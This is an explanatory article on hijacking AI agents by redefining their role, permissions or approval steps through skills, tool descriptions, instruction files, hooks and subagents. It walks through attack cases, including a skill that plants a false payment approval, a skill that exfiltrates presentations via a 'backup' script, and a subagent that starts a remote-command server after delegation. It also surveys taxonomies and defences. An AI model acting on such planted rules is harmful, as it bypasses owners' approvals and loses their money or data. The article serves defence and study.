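# Agent hijacking by redefining an AI agent's role, permissions or approval checks

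## What an agent's definition consists of and who writes it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. An agent's definition is the text and settings that hold its standing rules about what it is for, what it may do and when it must stop and ask. In agent hijacking by redefinition, someone with no right to change these rules changes them, often through a file or package that the agent's owner installed for some other purpose, and the agent then follows the altered rules.

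An agent's definition usually has several authors, which gives attackers an opening. The company that built the software writes some parts, the agent's owner writes others, and strangers who publish add-ons write a growing share.

### The model, the harness and the context window

For example, a bookkeeping agent might pay the invoices a small firm receives from its suppliers. The agent must ask before paying an account it has never paid, a rule written in its system prompt, which is the text the model receives first. Separately, the software around the model holds every payment above 500 euros until the owner approves it.

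That surrounding software is the harness. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes it as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka similarly writes that, strictly speaking, the agent is the decision-making loop that the model drives, and the harness is the scaffold that supplies context, tools and a place to run them.

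The model on its own can only produce text. To pay an invoice, it writes a structured request that names the payment tool, the account and the amount. The harness reads the request, checks it against any rules it has, runs or refuses it, and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then chooses the next step, and the cycle repeats until the job is done.

Apart from its training, the model can use only what is in its context window, the text it receives as input. In Claude Code, the window holds the conversation, file contents, command output, instruction files, memory, loaded skills and the system's own instructions. So the owner's sentence about new accounts is in the same window as the invoices. When a long job fills the window, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost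 when this happens, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file.

### Rules the model is told and rules the harness enforces

The bookkeeping agent has one told rule and one enforced rule. The told rule, about new accounts, exists only as text in the context window, and the model may or may not follow it. If the model skips the question and pays 300 euros to an unknown account, nothing stops the payment. The enforced rule is the 500-euro hold. The harness compares the amount with the limit before it runs the payment, regardless of what the model has read or concluded.

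Anthropic makes the same separation for Claude Code, where instructions in a prompt or an instruction file shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. Its page on instruction files calls them "context, not enforced configuration" and adds that if two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. An earlier version of that page, *How Claude remembers your project*, advises organisations to block tools and file paths in settings, and to put code style and reminders about data handling in instruction text. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* (2026) gives much the same advice to users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

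An enforced rule can still leave gaps, because it covers only what it checks. The 500-euro hold, for example, checks the amount but not whether the account is new. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that a rule naming a program is not a security boundary around that program. Duke University reported in April 2026 that Codex could read almost any file on a computer regardless of its configuration, although OpenAI's documentation described read access as configurable.

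Some approval checks rely on both a model and the harness. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most actions in place of the user, and the harness enforces its verdict. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode.

A lecture at UT Austin reduces permission systems to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? The bookkeeping agent's owner has answered the second question in both a sentence and a software check. Most of what follows depends on whether an attacker has changed the sentence or the check.

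### The carriers of the definition

An agent's definition consists of nine kinds of text and file. The table describes them as they work in Claude Code. Other products have close equivalents. For example, OpenAI's *Customization* lists instruction files, memories, skills, connected tools and subagents for Codex.

| Carrier | Who normally writes it | When it takes effect | Told or enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
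| System prompt | Maker of the harness; the owner can add to it or replace it | Every request to the model | Told |
| Tool description | Supplier of the tool | At the start, or when the model looks for a tool | Told |
| Skill | Anyone, often a third party | Name and description at the start, the rest when the task seems to need it | Told, though its scripts run as code |
| Instruction file | Owner, colleagues or an organisation | At the start; files in subfolders when the agent works there | Told |
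| Memory file | The agent itself | At the start, up to a size limit | Told |
| Subagent definition | Owner or plugin author | When the main agent delegates a task | Instructions told, tool access enforced |
| Plugin | Often a third party | At the start of every session | Either, depending on its parts |
| Hook | Owner or plugin author | At fixed points, such as before a tool call | Enforced when it blocks a call |
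| Settings file | Owner, colleagues or an IT department | Before each tool call | Enforced |

In Claude Code, the system prompt does not include instruction files or the list of available skills, according to Anthropic's glossary. The harness inserts them into the conversation as "system reminders", which reach the model inside a user message or, on some models, as a separate system message. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) had described the names and descriptions of skills as going into the system prompt. The same text can therefore arrive in the system prompt or in the conversation, depending on the product and its version, which matters when a model is trained to rank its sources of instruction.

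Tool descriptions come from outside by design. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to external tools. Under its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness requests a list of tools from a server (the program that offers them). The server returns each tool's name, description and input format, and the list may change over time. The payment company therefore writes the description from which the bookkeeping agent's model learns what the payment tool does and when to use it.

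A server can also attach annotations, which are labels for a tool's behaviour, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The specification requires the harness to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project gives the example of a harness that approves a trusted server's read-only tools automatically and asks for confirmation before destructive ones. OpenAI states that Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled as destructive. In both cases the harness enforces the approval rule, but it relies on a label that the tool's supplier wrote.

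A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, whereas a skill combines several steps and includes conditions for when to start and stop. This makes skills harder to supervise. According to *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Help Net Security's report on a white paper by the vendor Noma Security, a defender can watch the inputs and outputs of an MCP tool. With a skill, the defender can see that it loaded but can only guess which sentence in it led to a later action.

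A skill's header may list the tools the skill is allowed to use. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the specification for skills does not require a harness to act on this list. Claude Code applies it when authorising tool use, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents does not read it, so the skill runs with whatever tools the host application grants.

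Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md hold standing guidance for a project, a user or a whole organisation. Claude Code concatenates the files it finds, so none formally overrides another. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads its files before doing any work, starting with the user's global file and then the project's. In a shared project, anyone whose changes the maintainers accept is effectively an author of these instructions. Claude Code partly accounts for this by asking the user before it loads text that a project's instruction file imports from outside the working folder. Anthropic says the reason is that other people may commit files to the project.

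Memory files differ from the other parts of the definition because the agent writes them. Claude Code's model keeps notes on a user's corrections and preferences, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of these notes load at the start of each session. A note the agent writes while processing one month's invoices can therefore affect how it handles payments the next month.

A subagent is a helper to which the main agent delegates work. It has its own context window, system prompt, tool access and permissions. A plugin bundles skills, subagents, hooks and tool servers, so one click can install both instructions for the model and executable code. The names and descriptions of the plugin's skills and subagents are in the model's context on every turn, even in sessions that never use them. Anthropic notes that anything a plugin runs has the user's own privileges.

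Hooks are handlers that the harness runs at fixed points, not when the model chooses. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, but Anthropic explains that a hook that returns "allow" does not bypass rules that deny an action or require asking first.

Those rules are stored in settings files. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Some settings files belong to one user, some are part of a shared project, and an organisation can impose others that users cannot override. When a user answers an approval prompt with "don't ask again", the harness may save the answer as a rule in a local settings file, so the approval remains in effect after the session ends. Claude Code does not apply a project's own allow rules until the user marks the folder as trusted.

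### Why owners install definitions that strangers wrote

Third-party definitions save work, and good ones make agents perform better. Anthropic compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. The survey by Jiang and colleagues cites a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which curated skills raised the share of tasks agents completed by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. These results support using other people's expertise, but the gain came from curated skills, and an arbitrary download from a public registry may do much worse.

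The number of available skills grew quickly. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Li and colleagues report that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex. A study published in January 2026, when the format was only about three months old, scanned 42,447 skills, and community marketplaces came to list hundreds of thousands. The difference between these figures doesn't measure growth, because the first counts only the skills that one group of researchers examined and the second counts marketplace listings.

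This is partly because anyone who can write clear instructions can write a skill, and partly because the major marketplaces don't require a security review. By contrast, OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Plugins system, which ran from 2023 to April 2024, put each plugin through automated and human checks before publication and restricted it to the operations listed in its manifest. Few developers used it, partly because writing a plugin required programming.

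### Who may change what in the bookkeeping agent

Suppose now that the owner of the bookkeeping agent installs a third-party skill that tidies invoices. It puts dates and supplier names into a uniform format and flags missing fields. The parties involved have the following entitlements:

- The owner may change everything that is particular to this agent: the system prompt, the 500-euro limit, the instruction files, and the choice of tools and skills.
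- The maker of the harness may change the software that carries out the approval check, but not the limit that the owner set.
- The payment company may describe its own tool and keep that description up to date. When the agent may pay, and whom, is not its business.
- The author of the skill may decide how the agent tidies invoices. This covers formats, field names and the scripts that do the work, and nothing about new accounts, limits or approvals.
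- The agent may keep notes on its work, for instance that one supplier always bills in dollars. It may not grant itself permissions.
- The suppliers who send invoices may change no part of the definition. An invoice is material for the agent to process.

The owner has this division in mind, and a contract may state it, but the installation does not record it in a form the harness could check. Li and colleagues call the result a consent gap, in which the user approves a skill based on its description, but the approval covers every action available to the agent and carries over into later sessions. The owner agreed to tidier invoices, but the skill's instructions will reach a model that can also make payments. For amounts up to 500 euros, the only rule about new accounts is a sentence in the same context window as those instructions.

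## What redefinition is and how it differs from ordinary prompt injection

Suppose the invoice-tidying skill's notes on date formats include a sentence saying that the firm has already approved all changes to supplier accounts. The owner never gave that approval, and the skill's author had no right to give it. But the model reads the sentence in the same context window as the owner's rule about new accounts, and if it treats the sentence as true, it will stop asking for approval.

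A change to an agent's definition is a redefinition when it meets three conditions:

1. Its author is not entitled to set the rule in question.
2. The agent or its harness takes the content as part of the definition.
3. The change governs decisions that the agent makes later.

The author of a skill may be entitled to instruct an agent on some subjects but not others. The author may decide how the agent writes dates, so a skill that changes the date format on every invoice for a year isn't a redefinition. But the same author has no say over whom the firm pays, even in the same file. To tell whether an instruction is a redefinition, one therefore has to know what it is about and who may decide that, as well as where it came from.

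The condition doesn't require malice. The author may have written the sentence for their own company, where it was true, and then published the skill without reconsidering it. Users at other companies who install the skill then get a rule their company never made.

If the content is in a settings file, one can check whether it has become part of the agent's definition by seeing whether the harness applies the new rule. If it is text that the model reads, only the agent's behaviour shows this. For example, if the model reads the sentence about approvals and still asks the owner, the attempted redefinition has failed.

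The condition about later decisions distinguishes a rule from an order. An order to pay one account has no further effect once the agent has paid, whereas a rule also applies to future invoices, including those from suppliers its author has never heard of.

### Role, permissions and approval steps

A redefinition can change an agent's role, its permissions or its approval steps.

An agent's role is what it understands its job to be. Suppose a skill's text adds settling suppliers' complaints to the bookkeeping agent's job of paying invoices. The agent gains no new tools or access. But it now sees an email demanding early payment as its own work instead of leaving it for the owner, and it can deal with the email using the payment tool it already has.

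Permissions determine which actions the agent may take, and approval steps determine which of those need approval first. Claude Code's settings, for example, sort actions into deny, ask and allow. Moving a tool from "deny" to "allow" changes a permission, while moving it from "ask" to "allow" removes an approval step. The distinction is less clear in plain-text rules. The sentence about supplier accounts removes an approval step, but in practice it also lets the agent pay accounts it could not previously have paid on its own.

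The distinction matters for defence because software can enforce permissions and approval steps much more easily than it can enforce a role. A harness can check whether a payment exceeds 500 euros, but it has no comparable way to check whether settling a complaint is part of the agent's job. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Jie Li, 2026) describes the same gap at supercomputing centres, where agents work under their users' accounts. Authentication, file permissions and quotas define what an account may do, but they don't record what a particular task was for.

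### Two attacks on the bookkeeping agent

In the first attack, someone posing as a supplier sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay 450 euros to a particular account. The amount is below the 500-euro limit, so the harness does not hold the payment. The agent has never paid this account, so the owner's instructions require it to ask first, but the model may follow the hidden instruction instead. If it does, the firm loses 450 euros.

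When the attack uses a skill, the attacker publishes the tidying skill with the sentence about approved account changes and waits for people to install it. The sentence doesn't specify an account or an amount. The attacker steals the money later by sending an ordinary invoice, with no hidden text, that gives a new account number for a supplier the firm already pays. Fraudsters have long sent such invoices to human bookkeepers, and the owner's rule about new accounts is meant to catch them.

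The owner lets the agent receive invoices so that it can process them, and never wanted it to take instructions from them. But the owner installed the skill so that the agent would follow the skill's instructions.

The skill also affects more decisions. It applies to every payment to a changed account, up to the limit, whereas the hidden order affects one payment. An attacker who sends one false invoice for 450 euros each month takes 5,400 euros in a year without the harness ever holding a payment. Criminals who don't know about the skill also profit if they happen to send the firm a false change of account.

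The hidden order stays in the context window until the session ends or the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. The skill, however, returns in every session. Its description loads at the start, so an attacker who puts the sentence there also reaches sessions that don't involve tidying an invoice. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt*, planted a harmful line in a skill and found that putting it in the description rather than the body made no difference.

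The hardest difference to deal with is that a detector can't flag a skill merely because it contains instructions. An instruction in the invoice is suspicious in itself, because an invoice has no reason to address the software that reads it, but a skill consists of sentences addressed to the agent. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) observe in *MalSkillBench*, a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, that a benign skill also defines a role, a response policy and an output goal. The detector therefore has to judge whether these serve the skill's advertised task.

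The sentence about supplier accounts is difficult even by that standard. The owner's rule requires the agent to get approval for a new account, and the sentence reports that someone has given it, so it isn't phrased as an instruction and doesn't contradict the rule. To recognise the problem, a detector would need to know that this agent can make payments, that its owner requires approval for new accounts, and that a formatting skill has no authority over either. A marketplace scanner can examine only the skill. The same sentence may be harmless in another owner's agent that files invoices but cannot pay them.

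Schmotz and colleagues give a similar example, in which a scanner must distinguish an instruction to share a file with the user's team from a nearly identical one to share it with outsiders.

### How published terms classify these attacks

Researchers and standards bodies already use several terms for these attacks. The terms differ mainly in whether they classify an attack by how it reaches the agent, by its effect or by the form of its text.

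The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies these attacks by how the malicious instructions reach the agent. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December, defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing it to take unintended, harmful actions. A later NIST post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, treats "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" as synonyms.

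NIST's tests show how broad the term is. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task planted in the data. An agent that completes the malicious task even once counts as hijacked, whether or not its rules have changed for the next task. The term is also narrower than redefinition in one respect, because the attacker's material must look like typical data, such as an email, a file or a website. That excludes a skill installed by the agent's owner.

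The security organisation OWASP classifies attacks mostly by their effect. "Agent goal hijack" is first on its list of ten risks for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, illustrate it with EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path. The vendors LatticeFlow and Snyk restate it in nearly identical words and add the manipulation of task selection. Both vendors include many attack routes, such as deceptive tool outputs and forged messages from other agents.

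Both attacks on the bookkeeping agent fit that description. But OWASP also has separate entries for abuse of identity and privileges, compromised tools and plugins, and poisoned memory. A skill that plants a false approval in the agent's memory could belong under three of the ten headings. This overlap is harmless in a checklist for defenders, though it makes the list a poor basis for counting redefinitions.

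Jie Li comes closer with the term "hijacked authorized agent". This is an agent that material encountered in normal work has drawn away from the user's task, even though the account's permissions and tool settings don't forbid any of its steps. In Li's example, a user belongs to two research projects and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. Poisoned text in the job's log leads the agent to read project B's files. The operating system records this as permitted activity by a legitimate member of both projects.

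The attacker here has violated the authority that the debugging task implied, which is very close to the condition about entitlement. But Li has no condition about later decisions, so a single redirected action counts. Li also assumes that the agent starts with correctly configured access and that the attacker can influence only what the agent reads or receives. The paper is a threat model and research agenda without experiments, so it supports the concept but not any estimate of how often such attacks work.

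The nearest published category to redefinition is "control-plane hijacking". *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 263 risky skills from public marketplaces, uses the term for skills that covertly rewrite an agent's policy for making decisions. The typical patterns it lists are standing rules to trust selected sources, suppress warnings, skip confirmation or send requests along a fixed path.

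Liu and colleagues assign each skill to exactly one category, according to its main effect. Skills that mainly gain a reusable credential, login or elevated access go under "authority expansion", and those that mainly leave something behind for later sessions, such as a changed memory file or a hook, go under "persistence implantation". A skill that writes a false approval into the agent's memory meets all three conditions for redefinition but may be classed as persistence implantation, in which case a count of control-plane hijacking alone would miss it. The category boundaries are also somewhat imprecise, because Liu and colleagues had language models label the skills using instructions that describe control-plane hijacking more loosely, as redirecting or expanding control over agents, tools or workflows.

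Guo and colleagues sort malicious skills into 15 behaviours, six of which target the agent's reasoning. Role hijack replaces the agent's identity with a persona. Instruction override tells the agent to disregard earlier instructions, and safety bypass tells it to ignore safety rules. Goal hijacking covertly redirects its task. These categories largely describe the form an attack takes. The sentence about supplier accounts fits them badly because it contains no persona, cancels no instruction and doesn't mention safety.

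Guo and colleagues also describe attacks on the "control plane", but they include cases that Liu and colleagues would probably classify differently. In one, a skill's setup script added a hook to the agent's settings, and every new session then fetched and ran the attacker's code. Liu and colleagues list changed hooks under persistence. The two benchmarks' figures for "control-plane" attacks are therefore not directly comparable.

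The table applies each term to the two attacks on the bookkeeping agent.

| Term | Invoice with a hidden order to pay one account | Skill stating that account changes are approved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking (NIST) | Yes | Only if a skill counts as data |
| Agent goal hijack (Sotiropoulos and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Hijacked authorized agent (Jie Li) | Yes | Yes, if the task excludes unapproved payments |
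| Control-plane hijacking (Liu and colleagues) | No, skills only | Yes |
| Authority expansion (Liu and colleagues) | No, skills only | No, the agent gains no credential |
| Role hijack and instruction override (Guo and colleagues) | No, skills only | No |
| Safety bypass (Guo and colleagues) | No, skills only | Arguably |
| Redefinition | No | Yes |

### Why separating data from instructions is not enough

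The usual account of prompt injection goes back to Greshake and colleagues. As Jie Li recounts, they showed in 2023 that instructions in retrieved content, rather than from the user, could change the behaviour of an application built on a language model. The results included leaked data and persistent compromise.

NIST traces such attacks to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Agents generally combine the developer's instructions and the task material in one input, so an attacker who controls some of the material can disguise instructions as part of the task. This suggests keeping the developer's instructions separate from the task material.

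Suppose a separator correctly labels every piece of text as data or instruction, and the model never acts on an instruction it finds in data. The invoice attack would then fail, because its hidden instruction arrives as data.

The attack through a skill still works even if a separator correctly distinguishes instructions from data. The owner installed the skill for the agent to follow, and labelling its text as data would make it useless. The separator must therefore pass the skill's text as instructions, including the sentence about supplier accounts. To stop the attack, the system needs to limit what the skill's author may instruct the agent about. The agent would then follow the author's instructions about date formats but ignore any about payments.

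Schmotz and colleagues argue in their paper on skills that, because an agent typically interprets every line of a skill as an instruction, defences that detect instructions in data are invalid here by definition. Li and colleagues write that injection attacks on conventional software exploit a parser that fails to keep code and data apart, whereas in skills nobody has defined such a separation. Defining one would help with the web pages and documents that a skill tells the agent to fetch, but not with the skill's own text, which would still count as instruction.

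Schmotz and colleagues showed how little an attacker needs. They added a line to a skill that Anthropic had published for editing PowerPoint files, telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server. They then asked Claude Code to change a slide, and whenever it requested permission, they chose the option not to be asked again. The agent uploaded the file without further questions and reported that it had made a backup.

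A backup after editing is a plausible step in a skill, so even a model that perfectly distinguished data from instructions would still have run the script. The problem was that the skill's author had no right to a copy of the presentation. Schmotz and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment depended on a user who gave broad approval and did not read the script. It was also a demonstration, with no success rate across many trials.

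In Claude's web interface the same skill failed, because the system allowed outgoing network traffic only to package managers (services that supply software components). This limit applied however the model interpreted the skill, but it didn't cover links opened by the user. Schmotz and colleagues changed the skill so that the agent's reply included a link containing a password from the presentation. If the user opened the link, the password would leak.

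There is some broader evidence that defences against ordinary injection transfer poorly to skills. Guo and colleagues tested six such defences on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. DataSentinel, a trained classifier, caught 99.7 percent of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,979 of the benign ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 6 benign skills but missed 3,436 malicious ones.

These results are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. The misses are weak evidence because many of the malicious skills carry their attack in code, which tools of this kind were not designed to find. The false alarms are more relevant, since benign skills are full of legitimate instructions. However, Guo and colleagues attribute the false alarms to long, code-heavy texts, so the instructions may be only part of the cause.

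The underlying problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file for debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

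The compiler was the confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacked that authority. Customers were supposed to name an output file, and the compiler read the name correctly, so it had not mistaken data for instructions. The problem was that it held authority from both the company and the customer and had no way to specify which it was using when it opened the file. Hardy's solution tied the authority to the request, so that customers could direct output only to files they could already write to.

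The bookkeeping agent is in much the same position. The skill's author cannot pay anyone from the firm's account, but the agent can, and it may do so because the author told it to. Hardy's solution is harder to apply here. An operating system can check who supplied a file name, which is a discrete input, but nobody can readily trace how a sentence in a context window influences a decision, and the harness receives only the resulting request to pay. Jie Li makes a similar point about supercomputers, where a permission check cannot show whether an action came from the user's request or from adversarial text in a log.

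Describing the limit to the model in words is also not enough. Liu and colleagues gave every agent they tested a system prompt telling it to put the user's goal above a skill's instructions and to consider that the user might not know of hidden risks. Every agent still carried out some unsafe actions, and the agents gave warnings least often for control-plane hijacking.

### Whether redefinition is only prompt injection by another route

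One could object that redefinition doesn't need a separate concept, since researchers mostly manage without one. Schmotz and colleagues call their attack a prompt injection, Li and colleagues discuss malicious skill instructions under that heading, and Guo and colleagues classify role hijack and instruction override as prompt-injection behaviours. The mechanism inside the model also looks the same. Text from several authors is in one context window, and the model gives some of it more weight than its author deserves. Persistence isn't unique to skills either, since Greshake and colleagues had already shown persistent compromise through retrieved content.

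Much of this is right, and the objection can go further. We can think of every author as having a level of authority over the agent. The supplier who sends an invoice has none, and the author of the skill has a little. In an ordinary injection, then, the agent obeys an instruction from someone with no authority. A system that enforced every author's limits perfectly would stop both attacks on the bookkeeping agent, so a single theory covers them.

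An agent can ignore every instruction from a source with no authority, such as an invoice, without losing anything. With a skill, the agent must follow some instructions and refuse others from the same file, so it needs to know the limits of the author's authority. Owners rarely write those limits down. Treating both attacks as prompt injection and improving the separation of data from instructions solves the easier problem of sources with no authority, but the agent still can't tell which of a skill's instructions to follow.

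Some redefinitions involve no prompt. When a plugin changes a settings file or a setup script adds a hook, the harness applies the new rule without involving the model, so even a model that resisted every injection could not stop the attack. "Prompt injection" is a poor name for this kind of attack, which is more like ordinary configuration tampering.

The objection does show that an attack can be both ordinary prompt injection and redefinition. The first term refers to how an attacker's text gets in, and the second refers to what has changed afterwards.

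### Hard cases

Hidden text on a web page can make an agent add a rule to its own instruction file. So far this is ordinary prompt injection, since the agent has obeyed text that it should only have read. The attack also becomes a redefinition when the harness next loads the file and gives the agent the rule as standing guidance. Neither the agent that added the rule nor the person who worded it on the page was entitled to set it.

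Separating data from instructions would have stopped the attack at the web page, but it no longer helps once the rule is in the instruction file, because that file is a legitimate source of instructions. OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning covers this later stage. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini that changed its behaviour long after the first interaction.

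Redefinition can also happen on a smaller scale, without any file. For example, hidden text in an invoice might be phrased as a company policy, which the model then applies to the other forty invoices in the batch. This redefinition ends with the session.

A skill whose description states that it skips confirmations is harder to classify. If the owner reads the statement, understands it and is entitled to waive the confirmations, then the owner has used the skill to change the rule, which may be unwise but is not redefinition. If the statement is on the fourth page of a file that the owner never opened, the skill's author has disclosed the change but no one has agreed to it. An employee who installs the skill on a company's agent may fully agree to the change and still have no right to waive the company's checks.

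For skills whose risk depends on context, Liu and colleagues ask whether the behaviour would be legitimate under "explicit, concrete, scope-limited authorization". That test is reasonable here too, and the limit on scope is especially important. An owner who lets a skill rename files without asking has not agreed to let the agent pay new accounts without asking. If the model applies the file permission to payments, the agent has exceeded what the owner authorised, even though the skill's author concealed nothing. Whether this is a redefinition depends on whether the skill's text covers payments. If it does not, the model has misinterpreted the text.

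Suppose a user deliberately installs a persona, say a brusque accountant with a fixed set of habits. This fails the condition about entitlement, because users may give their own agents whatever manner they like. Yet the text could be identical to one that Guo and colleagues would label a role hijack if a skill concealed it, so a scanner that looks only at the text cannot tell the two apart. If the persona also never troubles its employer with questions, the agent may lose an approval step. In that case the user has authorised the tone but not the loss of the approval step, so each sentence of the persona has to be judged separately.

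Finally, an owner may damage the definition without an attacker's involvement. The owner of the bookkeeping agent, tired of questions about how to spell suppliers' names, writes, "Stop asking me about suppliers." The agent also stops asking about new accounts. The loss could be as large as in the attack by skill, but this is a mistake and not a redefinition, since the owner was entitled to make the change. A check on who wrote the instruction would miss the mistake, because the owner wrote it. A warning about the effect of the edit would help, as would a rule about new accounts that the harness enforces.

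If the owner had copied the sentence from a stranger's list of useful settings, the answer would depend on whether the owner understood what the sentence would do, as with the skill whose shortcuts are disclosed.

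## How third-party text changes an agent's role and rules

The invoice-tidying skill can mislead the bookkeeping agent's model only if the model receives the skill's text. The harness delivers that text in stages and never shows the model who wrote it.

### How a skill loads

When a session starts, the model receives the name and description of every installed skill. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* requires only these two fields. The description can run to 1,024 characters and must cover what the skill does and when to use it. Neither field identifies the author. A name may not contain "anthropic" or "claude", which prevents one crude kind of impersonation, but authors otherwise choose names as they like. Li and colleagues add that no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so an author field would only contain whatever the author typed.

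The description also determines when the model uses the skill. The model compares the description with the user's request and has no register of verified skills to check, so its choice depends on what the skill's author wrote. Li and colleagues point out that the description loads even if the model never selects the skill, so a reviewer who reads the body closely but skims the header has focused on the part that the model reads less often.

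Suppose the owner asks the agent to tidy May's invoices. The request matches the description, so the model opens the skill's main file and loads the whole body into its context window. The model now has several more pages of text but still no information about who wrote the skill. It can compare the body with the description, and it might detect that a sentence on supplier accounts has little to do with date formats. But this only checks whether the skill is consistent, and a vague description makes even that hard to check.

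The model also cannot tell whether the skill's current text is the text the owner approved. According to Li and colleagues, approval attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a version of its content, and the harness does not compare the files with what the owner saw. If the skill's author, or someone who takes over the author's account, later changes the text, the old approval still applies.

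The body may refer the model to other files in the skill's folder, which it opens as needed, and to scripts, which it runs. Only a script's output enters the context window, not its code, so if a script for tidying invoices also edited another file, the model might receive only a count of tidied invoices.

Some skills send the agent to outside sources for more instructions, and even the skill's author may not know who wrote those instructions. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions.

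Anthropic now advises people to use skills only from trusted sources, meaning skills they wrote themselves or got from Anthropic. When it introduced skills in 2025, it also allowed less trusted ones if the user audited them thoroughly first. Taken literally, the newer advice rules out most skills on public marketplaces.

### Tool descriptions, instruction files and subagents

The harness at least knows which server supplied a tool description. Li and colleagues say MCP partly separates instructions from data, because the model calls a tool by filling in typed fields rather than following free-form directions. But the description is still free text, and the model reads it before deciding whether to call the tool.

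The model has even less information about who wrote an instruction file. A shared project's version history may record who added each line, but the harness loads the file without its history.

When a subagent's definition comes from a third party, the subagent starts with that party's text as its system prompt, which the harness developer normally writes.

### How placement gives text its rank

The model has no information about who wrote a piece of text, so it has to rely on where the harness put it. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace a class of attacks to this reliance. If the harness ran everything together, the model couldn't tell the owner's request from a supplier's invoice. The harness therefore sorts the model's input into the few message types that model providers support, and developers train models to give some types more weight than others.

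He and colleagues group these kinds of text into three levels. The tool level holds whatever a tool returns, such as the contents of a file the agent opens. The user level holds messages that the harness presents as the user's requests. The level they call system-effective holds text that the harness places above ordinary user messages. They examined captured requests, session histories, source code and the harnesses' behaviour in tests to find out where each kind of text arrives.

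| Level | Text that arrives there |
|---|---|
| Tool | Ordinary project files that the agent opens or searches |
| User | CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, AGENTS.md in Codex, GEMINI.md in Gemini CLI; the body of a skill in use |
| System-effective | QWEN.md in Qwen Code, AGENTS.md in Kimi and OpenCode; names and descriptions of installed skills; definitions of custom subagents |

An AGENTS.md file ranks equal to the user in Codex and above the user in Kimi and OpenCode. Someone who adds a line to the file in a shared project can't know how much weight it will have unless they know which product each colleague uses.

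None of the three levels fits the invoice-tidying skill, because a level applies to the whole text and the skill's author has authority over date formats but not payments. The skill's description, which the owner may barely have read, can outrank the owner's typed request.

Sources disagree about how much authority the skill's body has. Li and colleagues put it at operator level, the same level as the system prompt, while He and colleagues put it at user level. If the model opens the file with an ordinary command, as Anthropic describes, the body seems to arrive as a tool result, which has the least authority of the three. Each account may be right for some product or version. He and colleagues have better evidence for the harnesses they studied, because they examined how each one assembles the model's input, while Li and colleagues worked from the specification and other public documents.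 Li and colleagues acknowledge that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and the user.

### How text gains rank after it arrives

Text can also move to a higher privilege level. A harness often has to build a new context from existing material, for example when it starts a subagent or resumes a long-running goal. Let *P*(*c*) be the level at which content *c* first entered, and *P*ₖ(*c*) its level after *k* such rebuilds. He and colleagues define instruction privilege escalation as *P*ₖ(*c*) > *P*(*c*), where tool < user < system-effective.

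Suppose the bookkeeping agent opens a supplier's note, which arrives as tool output, and passes part of it to a subagent as a task. The harness presents the task to the subagent as a user message, without showing that the words came from the supplier. A subagent that has learned to obey users will then treat the supplier's words as the owner's request.

This differs from attacks in which text imitates the markers of a user or system message, which a model can learn to spot. Here the harness itself applied the label, so there is no forged marker to detect.

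The same thing happens with goals that the harness repeats until the agent finishes them, and with tasks that the agent schedules for later. Both come back as user messages. A scheduled task can also repeat, so a single instruction that the agent read in a file can become one that the agent keeps following. It then meets the condition about later decisions and counts as redefinition.

### What happened when researchers raised the rank of hostile text

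In the clearest demonstration, He and colleagues tested Codex running GPT-5.5. They put a request in a project's files to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the computer, and they did not hide this purpose in the server's code. When the main agent read the request in a file, it inspected the server and refused. When a subagent received the same request as a delegated task, it started the server.

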